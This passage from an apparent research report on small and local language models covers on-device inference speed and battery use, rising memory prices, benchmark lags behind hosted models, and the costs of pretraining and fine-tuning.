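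Krause used YaRN to extend the model's context window beyond the original 262,144 tokens, then hid short stories in book text about 990,000 tokens long and asked 64 questions, such as where a character was. The relevant facts were at least 500,000 tokens back. The model answered 51 questions correctly with ordinary sparse attention, 54 when it kept 65,536 tokens per layer in RAM, and 47 when it kept 16,384. This suggests the model can still find distant facts when most of the text is in flash. But each question depended on only a few sentences, a limitation shared by other tests that use planted facts.

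### Speed, reading time and battery life

Krause's headline figures are 14.1 tokens per second with a short context and 9.9 with a million tokens, both on the iPhone 18 Pro. They are the fastest runs, and longer ones were slower:

| Test on the iPhone 18 Pro | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| First 128 tokens of an answer, short context | 14.1 |
| First 512 tokens | 13.7 |
| Average over 8,192 tokens | 8.8 |
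| One hour without a fan (smaller version) | 8.1 |
| Answer about a million-token document, with a fan | 9.9 |

The bandwidth formula explains the first figure fairly well. Based on the sizes Krause gives, the phone reads about 3.5 GB of weights from RAM for each token, roughly as much as it would for a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. At 60 GB per second, that would limit it to 17 tokens per second.

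This is fast enough for a short reply but slow for a model that reasons before it answers, because 8,192 tokens of reasoning would take about 15 minutes.

The 9.9 figure also leaves out the time to read the document. Krause loaded a saved copy of the processed text, so the phone only had to read the question. To read new text, Millie 2 loads one layer's experts and runs thousands of prompt tokens through that layer before moving to the next. Near the end of the million-token document, the phone read another 16,384 tokens at 60.6 tokens per second, which took about four and a half minutes. At that rate, the full million tokens would take about four and a half hours, although the earlier parts may go faster. If the phone saves the result, the owner has to wait only once for each document, which would help more with a reference manual than with an inbox that changes every hour.

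Generating text for an hour drained the battery from 75% to 40%, and the smaller version wrote 29,001 tokens in that time. A full charge would therefore last a little under three hours and produce about 83,000 tokens. If reading uses power at a similar rate, reading a million-token document would take more than one full charge.

The same model runs more easily on a laptop. On a MacBook Air with 24 GB of RAM, it generated 20 tokens per second with short prompts and used about 7 GB.

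### Whether a local model has to be small

Millie 2 has about 18 times as many parameters as the 10-billion limit for a small model, but running it requires only enough RAM for the parts in use and enough flash storage for the rest. This considerably weakens one of the arguments for small models, that a phone has no room for a large one.

A larger model should also know more. Li's fit to total parameters predicts that a 4-billion-parameter model would answer about 34% of the factual questions and a 177-billion-parameter model about 60%. Millie 2 may fall short of its predicted score because heavy compression could erase rare facts. None of Krause's tests directly measures recall of such facts.

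Phone owners could instead use their storage for a larger model, Millie 2, which at 56 GB takes up about as much space as the larger estimate for Co-LMLM's index of Wikipedia. The index is easier to correct, but Millie 2 may recognise a rare disease without a search. Nobody has compared these two uses of the space, though a phone with 256 GB could hold both.

Part of the original proposal still holds, because Millie 2 does only as much work per token as a small model. Krause's results support the view that good reasoning can run on a phone's processor, but not that the model can do without a large store of knowledge. They also help people use models more than build them, because Krause adapted a finished model with fairly little training, after Alibaba had pretrained all 177 billion parameters.

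### What memory costs and who has enough

*Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026), which summarises research by the market analysts TrendForce, reports that high-end phones typically have 12 GB of RAM, mid-range ones 8 GB and many of the cheapest 4 GB. It puts the average for 2026 at 8.5 GB.

Not all of this is available to a model. When Krause kept the entire cache in RAM, the program on the iPhone stopped working soon after the weights and cache passed about 7.6 GB, or 63% of the phone's memory. If other phones allow the same share, they could run Qwen3-4B with these contexts:

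| Phone | RAM | Left for the cache after 2 GB of weights | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level | 4 GB | 0.5 GB | 3,600 tokens |
| Mid-range | 8 GB | 3.1 GB | 21,000 |
| High-end | 12 GB | 5.6 GB | 38,000 |

An 8-bit cache would nearly double these lengths. The figure for entry-level phones is probably too high, because the operating system takes up a larger share of their memory. A mid-range phone still has room for a good small model and several retrieved passages. Many phones in use have less memory than those now on sale, because most people keep a phone for years.

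Memory has become much more expensive, mainly because data centres for AI have been buying so much of it. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) estimated that contract prices for ordinary RAM rose 90 to 95% in the first quarter, and that PC memory prices at least doubled. For phone memory, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) put the second-quarter rise at 70% or more, and its *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* put the third-quarter rise at about 8 to 13%. These increases contradict *Local Models Within Reach*, which argued in spring 2026 that prices were returning to normal and that machines with 64 GB or 128 GB would soon be common among developers.

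Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, RAM makers' revenue rose 369% while shipments rose only about 4%, as TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports from the research firm Counterpoint. The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high as a year earlier. 황 (2026), in *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑*, gives Counterpoint's average as $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. At that price:

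- 2 GB for the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model costs about $30.
- 19.3 GB for the same model's cache at 131,072 tokens costs about $290.
- 56.3 GB to hold all of Millie 2 in RAM would cost about $860.

The average covers every kind of RAM, including server memory, so the price for phones may differ. Still, it gives developers a reason to shrink the cache and leave as much of a model as possible in flash. But flash is also getting more expensive. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports a forecast that flash prices will rise 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter.

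Rising memory prices have hit cheap phones hardest. Memory made up 54% of a low-end phone's parts cost in 2026, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 황. Killian (2026), in *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages*, gives a share of up to 64% and a forecast that budget phone sales would fall by 22%. Worldwide smartphone shipments fell 20% in the third quarter, to the lowest level for that quarter since 2012, according to Rojas (2026), in *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*. Only Apple and Samsung gained market share. People who buy cheap phones have the least memory for a local model, and demand for hosted AI is making it harder for them to get more.

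Personal computers face the same pressure. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that the supply of PC memory may shrink in 2027 as manufacturers switch production to servers. Prices for graphics card memory are still rising. The quarterly forecasts in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% in the price of ordinary RAM during 2027.

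## How local models compare with the best hosted models

The best model that fits on a good gaming computer is usually about as capable as the best hosted model from 6 to 12 months earlier. Models small enough to run on a phone are further behind, probably by more than a year.

### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI compared the best models that could run on one high-end gaming card with the best models anywhere. Assuming roughly 4-bit weights, a KV cache for 8,000 tokens and about 2 GB for other software, it estimated that Nvidia's RTX 4090 could hold a model of up to 28 billion parameters and the newer RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, up to 40 billion. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the best scores from models within the size limit and another to the best scores overall, and calculated how many months apart the lines were.

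| Test | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two anonymous answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

The best local model on LM Arena scored 1,382 and GPT-5 scored 1,461, which means people would prefer GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time. Local models were improving faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for hosted models.

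Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be longer. The result on LM Arena, where people ask their own questions, fits this warning. The assumption of 8,000 tokens also favours local models. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which would increase the cache from about 7 GB to 16 GB. An RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters.

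Newer scores suggest a similar lag. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, eight months after GPT-5 came out. Both scored 42 on the Intelligence Index. Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that a later version, Qwen 3.8 27B, had reached 52 by August. That is still below the 57 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, so the lag was at least six months if the index's scale did not change in between.

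A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scores between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) on Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks. This suggests a lag of 10 to 12 months, but the Qwen model's score is uncertain enough that the lag could be shorter or longer.

These scores may slightly overstate how well a local copy performs. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, notes that Artificial Analysis tests hosted models at full precision, and estimates that a 4-bit copy typically scores 1 to 3 points lower on the index.

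Local models lag much further on recalling facts. On an Artificial Analysis test that rewards factual recall and penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters scored −30. This weakness is expected under the proposal for small models, in which they look facts up instead of recalling them, but it makes a local model without a good datastore less useful than its overall score suggests.

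### Models small enough for a phone

Epoch's 2025 data also give a rough estimate of the lag for smaller models. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, released that August, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini 11 months earlier. But it scored only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a level that hosted models had passed by February 2024, at least 17 months earlier. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 lagged less, by about 8 months on GPQA Diamond and 12 on MMLU-Pro. A good score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a phone-sized model has caught up in general.

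The newest measurement is in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, which uses a different scale, the Progress Index. In November 2026, K2 Horizon 7B scored 263 and Qwen 3.8 27B scored 303. At 4 bits per weight, K2 Horizon would take up about 3.5 GB, which a high-end phone could hold.

Two larger models from spring 2026, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B, scored 261 and 254 on the same scale. On the older Intelligence Index, they had scored 43 and 39, close to GPT-5's scores at medium and low effort. K2 Horizon is therefore probably about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, 15 months earlier. This estimate depends on matching scores across two indexes, so it could easily be wrong by several months.

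### Open-weight models of any size

The shorter lags often reported in the news are for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months it had found in October 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best open-weight models 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on its Intelligence Index in April, compared with about 13 points behind the leading closed model a year earlier.

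Most of these models need far more memory than a personal computer has. GLM-5.2, which scored one point higher than Qwen 3.8 27B, has 753 billion parameters, according to Willison, and its weights would take up about 377 GB at 4 bits. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) tested models of this kind on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, using tasks such as extracting cause-and-effect diagrams from text. The best local model passed 76% of the tests and took 150 seconds per question, while Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 89% and took 17 seconds.

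The four-month figure is also generous to open models. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was statistically significantly better. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, and the best closed models took more than eight months to gain about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

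The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* estimates a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, which developers cannot tune for as easily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months in understanding photos of furniture assembly.

### Short questions and longer tasks

Small models do fairly well when they only have to answer a question from retrieved text. *As We May Search* (2026) gave four small local models the five best-matching passages for each of 300 questions. On the 147 questions with reference answers, the best local model came within 4 points of OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o mini. The difference could be chance with so few questions. GPT-4o mini was also well behind the best hosted models.

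*OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as tool-using agents on longer tasks. The table shows percentage scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and two models within this report's size limit.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Gemma 4 E4B, about 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the right tool in a single turn | 53.3 | 53.3 | 28.0 |
| Calendar, email and similar tasks (PinchBench) | 100.0 | 96.8 | 85.0 |
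| Airline and retail customer service | 89.5 | 77.1 | 56.1 |
| Telecom customer service | 89.4 | 75.3 | 61.3 |
| Research using live web searches | 90.0 | 77.5 | 51.0 |
| Doctoral-level research reports | 90.1 | 75.8 | 22.6 |
| General assistant questions (GAIA) | 62.0 | 35.0 | 28.2 |
| Competitive programming | 93.9 | 48.5 | 68.3 |
| Average | 83.5 | 67.4 | 50.1 |

The gap is usually wider on tasks with many steps, especially for the 4-billion-parameter model. The 9-billion-parameter model tied with Opus on single tool calls, though that test had only 15 cases. But the number of steps doesn't fully explain the gap, because the 9-billion-parameter model was furthest behind on competitive programming, where it had to write one correct program.

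These scores also depend on software adapted to small models. When the researchers put the 9-billion-parameter model into OpenClaw, an existing agent program set up for Opus, and changed nothing else, the PinchBench score fell from 96% to 62% and the GAIA score from 58% to 19%. Adjusting the prompts, tools and settings for the small model raised the scores to 88% and 42%. People who swap a local model into their usual software without adjusting it may therefore get much worse results than the model can produce.

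The researchers then had leading hosted models study the small model's failures and propose further changes, including extra training. The best version scored 100% on PinchBench. But PinchBench has only 23 tasks, and the researchers ran this process separately for each benchmark. The result is therefore better evidence that a small model can do a narrow, repeated job than that it can serve as a general assistant.

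Somewhat larger local models can do well as agents. Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.5 27B at 55 on its index of agent tasks, compared with 46 for GPT-5 at medium effort. Developers had spent the months between the two releases training models for this kind of work, so the newer local model could beat the older hosted one. Opus 4.6 is a fairer comparison because it came out in the same month as other Qwen3.5 models.

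### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

A lag in months measures how long people wait for a local model to match today's best hosted model, but not how much more the hosted model can do in the meantime.

Suppose the length of the longest task a hosted model can usually complete doubles every four months, and local models are always 12 months behind. That length doubles three times in 12 months, so the longest task a local model can usually complete is always one-eighth as long.

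| | Hosted model | Local model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 hours | 1 hour | 7 hours |
| In one year | 64 hours | 8 hours | 56 hours |
| In two years | 512 hours | 64 hours | 448 hours |

The lag and the ratio stay the same, but the difference in task length grows from most of a working day to about 11 working weeks. Faster progress would increase the ratio too. If the doubling time fell to three months, the hosted model's tasks would be 16 times as long as the local model's with a 12-month lag.

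The growing difference between local models and the best hosted models matters much less for tasks with a clear limit, such as sorting email. A single test with a maximum score also stops measuring the difference once both kinds of model score near that maximum.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and uses different benchmarks for each. At the start of each period, a closed model moved ahead on a new kind of work, and open models then caught up. In the reasoning period, open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model. In the agent period, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

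Open models are therefore catching up faster on each new kind of work, but by then the leading models have often advanced further. Cloutier and colleagues studied open models of any size, and models small enough to run on a laptop take longer to catch up.

### How many everyday questions a local model can answer

Most questions people ask do not require the best model. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 local models on about a million single questions. Half were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. The study counts a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters per token, so it includes gpt-oss-120b, which needs a computer with a lot of memory.

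The headline result is that local models could handle 88.7% of the questions. This figure counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right, as though the user always knew which one to ask. Individual models did much less well:

| Model | Questions answered successfully |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 49.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 57.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.4% |
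| Best local model chosen for each question | 88.7% |

Having many models to choose from inflates the last figure. Some of the test questions had ten possible answers, and if 20 models guessed at random on one of these, at least one would be right 88% of the time. This explains how the local models could collectively beat the three best hosted models on three of the four sets of questions.

The standard for the ChatGPT prompts was also fairly low. An AI judge counted a local model's answer as successful if it was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, even if the best hosted model would have done better. The best single local model succeeded on 88.9% of these prompts but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems. Local models therefore seem well suited to ordinary advice and writing but less suited to technical work.

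Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the share of questions a single local model could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. Some of this gain came from using a bigger computer to run a larger model, with about 120 billion total parameters in 2025 compared with 47 billion in 2023. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-bit version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 38% of a sample of the questions and took 37 seconds for each.

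A local model can also pass hard questions to a hosted one. One simulation of this combined four local models of up to 20 billion parameters with Qwen3-235B in a data centre. If the system chose correctly between them 80% of the time, it used 64% less energy and cost 59% less than sending everything to the large model. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, so a hosting company could save about as much by running small models in its own data centre.

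### Renting a model or running one

Hosted models have been getting cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with historical prices and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year, so tasks that cost $1 would cost 10 to 20 cents a year later. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of about 31 a year for the highest level of performance in the study, but only 1.7 for the lowest.

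The cost of running whole benchmarks stayed the same or rose, because newer models are often larger and write more before they answer. People satisfied with last year's performance can pay much less for it, but those who always want the best model may not save anything.

Hosted models are hard to beat on energy use because many users share the same hardware. In the *Intelligence per Watt* tests, a data-centre chip serving 64 requests at once used about one twenty-eighth as much energy per answer as an Apple M4 Max running the same 8-billion-parameter model. That figure excludes energy for cooling and other equipment, but it is close to Goedecke's estimate that running a model at home takes 30 times the resources. Phones compare much better. The iPhone used about 350 joules per question with the 4-billion-parameter model, less than the roughly 550 joules the data-centre chip used with the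 8-billion-parameter model.

By a rough calculation, a $2,500 graphics card would have to run continuously for about 40 months to pay for itself. Artificial Analysis lists a hosted price of $0.47 for Qwen 3.8 27B, which by its usual convention is per million tokens. At that price, $2,500 buys 5.3 billion tokens, which the card would take 20 months to process at an assumed 100 tokens per second. Electricity roughly doubles that time if the card draws 500 watts and power costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few people would use a card that much, but anyone who already owns a suitable phone or laptop doesn't need to buy one.

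*OpenJarvis* reports API fees about 800 times lower for local use than for Opus 4.6, but it counts hardware and electricity separately. It also compares an open model with an expensive closed one, although people could rent the open model instead of running it locally. At the paper's figure of $0.009 per question, 100 questions a day to Opus would cost about $330 a year.

People may still prefer a local model for privacy or offline use, or because its behaviour and cost are more predictable. Gundlach and colleagues found that the lowest price for some older models rose when low-cost hosts stopped offering them. Someone who has built a system around a particular model can keep using a local copy indefinitely. Hosted prices may also fall more slowly in future, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply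 them.

### What people choose

Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI use goes to small or local models. Local use is hard to count because a model on a laptop can run without sending a record to anyone. The best available figures are for hosted open models. Cloutier and colleagues report that one host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. This shows strong demand for open models, but many of the most popular ones are very large.

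A lower price or a higher benchmark score does not always decide which model people use. Cloutier and colleagues gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5 but still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, still pays for the most intelligent model. He argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open ones make established tasks much cheaper.

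In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicts that open models will take on more of the repetitive automated work, and that this will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields. That would suit small models, but the prediction is about models that businesses pay to use through an API. Small models could therefore become much more common without many more people running them on their own devices.

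## What it costs to build a model and who can pay

Adapting a small model costs a few dollars, pretraining a very weak one costs about $100, and pretraining a good one takes around $1 million of computing. A university consortium or a medium-sized company could raise $1 million, but few individuals could. The leading AI companies spend tens of thousands of times as much each year.

### From model size to dollars

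Developers can estimate the computation for a pretraining run with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per token.

To turn this into money, assume that a data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of its theoretical maximum, and rents for $2 an hour. It follows that

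GPU-hours ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* / (1.44 × 10^18)

Ponkshe and colleagues trained the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM on 44 billion tokens, so it needed about 260 GPU-hours. Commercial small models use far more text. Google trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on 4 trillion tokens (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025), and Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model, including the smallest, on 36 trillion (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Hugging Face used 11.2 trillion for SmolLM3, which it built for phones and similar devices.

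| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QueryLM | 1.4 billion | 44 billion | 260 | $510 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 67,000 | $130,000 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 140,000 | $280,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 600,000 | $1.2 million |

The rule can underestimate the GPU-hours needed. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, training the model took 24 days on 384 H100s, or about 221,000 GPU-hours, compared with the rule's estimate of 140,000. Large clusters rarely run at full efficiency, partly because the chips have to wait for each other. Rental prices also vary, and some of the budgets below assume $3 per GPU-hour.

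### Adapting an existing model

Connecting a model to documents takes almost no computing. To build an index that can be searched by meaning, a network processes each document once, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A network with 600 million parameters could index all 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia in about three GPU-hours, for $7. A clinic's treatment guidelines might come to 5 million tokens and cost about a cent to index. The main expense is the time someone spends collecting the documents, keeping them up to date and checking the answers.

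Fine-tuning is also cheap. The search-heavy fine-tuning described earlier used 35 million tokens, and by the same rule an 8-billion-parameter model could train on that many in a little over an hour. Real runs take longer. For example, training Qwen3-8B to split long inputs into short calls took 48 hours on one chip, which would cost about $100. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion more tokens, perhaps to teach it a new language or a technical field, would cost about $33,000.

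Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) advises most people against pretraining their own model. It warns that many training projects fail because nobody needed the model, and suggests first spending a few days trying to get the desired result from an existing one. It recognises a few good reasons to pretrain, such as a research question, an unusual kind of data, or a regulator that wants to know exactly what went into the model. Hugging Face itself pretrains models to fill gaps in what others have released.

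### What $100 of pretraining buys

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a short, free program that covers every stage of building a chatbot, from raw text to a web page where people can talk to it. Training the original model took about four hours on eight rented H100s, at $24 an hour for all eight. According to Willison, the model has about 561 million parameters and should run on almost anything, including a cheap Raspberry Pi.

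It isn't a useful assistant. It scored 31.5% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. It solved 7.6% of school maths problems, even after reinforcement learning, and 8.5% of short programming tasks. Karpathy says talking to it is like talking to a kindergartener. An $800 version with 1.9 billion parameters outperforms GPT-2, but he says it still makes a lot of mistakes and invents many facts.

The cost of matching GPT-2's performance fell by a factor of about 900 in seven years, or 2.6 per year. The original cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and by March 2026 *nanochat* could match it in two hours for $48. This decline is slower than the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for training methods alone, which supports the suspicion that small developers gain less from progress than large ones. But this is only one example, and the 2019 cost is approximate.

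One of the largest recent cuts in training time came from switching to a better text dataset, released by Nvidia, which reduced the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 on the same chips. Anyone can use the dataset, so other developers can easily benefit from this kind of improvement.

The program opens up development mainly by letting people learn and experiment. Karpathy often tests ideas on a model that trains in about five minutes, and a student could do the same for a couple of dollars. But ideas that work on such small models don't always work on larger ones, and testing them at a useful size costs much more.

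### Why the best small models train on so much text

Under the Chinchilla law, a model should be trained on 20 tokens per parameter. For a 4-billion-parameter model, that is 80 billion tokens, at a cost of about $2,700. Alibaba used 450 times as many tokens, which can still make sense because the law doesn't account for the cost of running the model.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who introduced the law in 2022, based it on a formula for loss:

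loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little training text. A developer who has to keep the model small can still reduce the third term by training on more text. The last column below shows how large a model trained on the standard 20 tokens per parameter would have to be to do equally well.

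| Training text for a 4-billion-parameter model | Cost at $2 an hour | Predicted loss | Equally good model with 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion tokens | $2,700 | 2.27 | 4 billion parameters |
| 1 trillion | $33,000 | 2.09 | 14 billion |
| 10 trillion | $330,000 | 2.01 | 31 billion |
| 36 trillion | $1.2 million | 1.98 | 42 billion |

The 42-billion-parameter model would cost about $290,000 to train, a quarter as much as the small model. But it would need more than ten times as much computation per token, and it would not fit on a phone without unusual engineering. If 10 million people each used the small model for 10,000 tokens a day, the computation saved would offset the extra computation used to train it in under three months.

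With a local model, however, the developer pays for the extra training while device owners get the savings. Paying for it makes sense for a company that sells phones or wants other businesses to build on its models. A university or volunteer group gets no such return, so it is more likely to stop training at a trillion tokens.

The formula also puts a limit on how much extra text can help. The last 26 trillion tokens cost about $870,000 and reduce the loss by only 0.03. Even unlimited text would leave the small model only about as good as a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. These figures are rough because Hoffmann and colleagues tested no models with anything near 9,000 tokens per parameter. The loss also measures text prediction in general. Li found that factual recall depends more heavily on the number of parameters, so a 4-billion-parameter model would recall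 fewer facts than the 42-billion-parameter one.

### Failed experiments, data and staff

The final training run is only part of a project. Hugging Face published a full account of the computing it used to pretrain SmolLM3:

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main run, including downtime | 276,480 | $553,000 |
| Experiments for pretraining | 69,120 | $138,000 |
| Experiments for a later stage on selected text | 46,080 | $92,000 |
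| A restart and debugging | 46,080 | $92,000 |
| Total | 437,760 | $876,000 |

Work outside the main training run added 58% to that run's cost. The total, which excludes post-training, is about three times the estimate from the 6 × *N* × *D* rule for the model.

The team ran more than 100 experiments, changing one thing at a time to identify what caused any improvement. Its standard experiment trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. This took eight H100s about a day and a half and would cost roughly $600, about as much as the whole QueryLM run in the first table.

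Developers can't easily skip these experiments because their intuitions are often wrong. For instance, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers look like excellent training text, probably because their style is so narrow. Some problems appear only at full scale. The SmolLM3 team had to restart training after a trillion tokens because of an error in how it had split the model across chips.

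Staff costs can be modest. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough computing could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, although they would need more colleagues for post-training or additional languages. SmolLM3 took about three months. At $200,000 a year each, three people would cost $150,000 over that period, much less than the computing. But the SmolLM3 team had already built two generations of small models and a large public dataset. Hugging Face's first big project, the 175-billion-parameter BLOOM, took a year and dozens of contributors. A new group could copy the published recipe but would still have to learn to recognise when something has gone wrong.

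Preparing the training text also costs money, and Hugging Face says the quality of the data matters more than any other part of the process. Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety. Even with a labelling model of 1 billion parameters, this would take about 42,000 GPU-hours, or $83,000. Alibaba also used earlier Qwen models to extract text from PDFs and to write textbooks, questions and code, which together came to trillions of tokens. It could spread these costs over eight Qwen3 models, which a group building only one model can't do.

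The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is one of the few developers that publish enough to show what a whole project costs. In November 2025, it released Olmo 3 with its training text, code and intermediate versions. Training the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, or about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The model is larger than those usually called small, but it shows that a well-funded non-profit can build a strong model in the open.

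### What the leading companies spend

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that this spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

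A single training run accounts for little of this spending. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes post-training. At the prices used here, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so one quarter's spending could have paid for about 70 runs of that size.

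McCandlish's statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the largest. Our World in Data's highest estimate of training compute for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That much compute would cost about $1.3 billion. About half of the notable models in its database have no estimate, including many of the newest.

The rest of the money goes mostly on serving customers and on research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. These figures are approximate because they come from press reports of the company's projections.

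McCandlish said much of the recent progress came from better methods, not just more computing. A method is easier to copy than a data centre, but companies keep many of their best methods secret, and finding new ones takes many experiments. Hugging Face needed more than 100 experiments to make a 3-billion-parameter model, so a company that can afford thousands at a larger scale has a big advantage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

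McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on methods. Those systems need computing power too, so the speedup would probably widen the leaders' advantage before their discoveries reached anyone else.

### Who has the hardware

Most university researchers could build something like QueryLM but not something like SmolLM3. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five. The survey was small, and researchers with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to respond.

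The same study found that academics could do more than people often assume. EleutherAI trained Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on 64 chips in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that a lab with newer chips and better settings could train the same model on four chips in 18 days.

Modern small models take far more computing to train, because they train on much more text. With eight H100s, a lab could train the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM in about 32 hours, but SmolLM3's main run would take almost four years and Qwen3-4B would take more than eight. A lab with a few chips can therefore study new ways of training small models, but it needs a grant, a donor or a national supercomputer to produce a model that people would choose to use.

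In 2025, Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at Oxford mapped where the main cloud companies offer AI chips and found them in only about 30 countries. Most of the providers were American or Chinese. Developers in other countries can rent the chips over the internet, but they have to pay in foreign currency, send their data abroad and accept that another government might cut off their access.

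Public funding can fill part of the gap. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, two models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages and published the method. By the rule above, the smaller model would cost about $1 million to train on rented chips. Few countries have a suitable supercomputer, but several countries could share the cost of one model.

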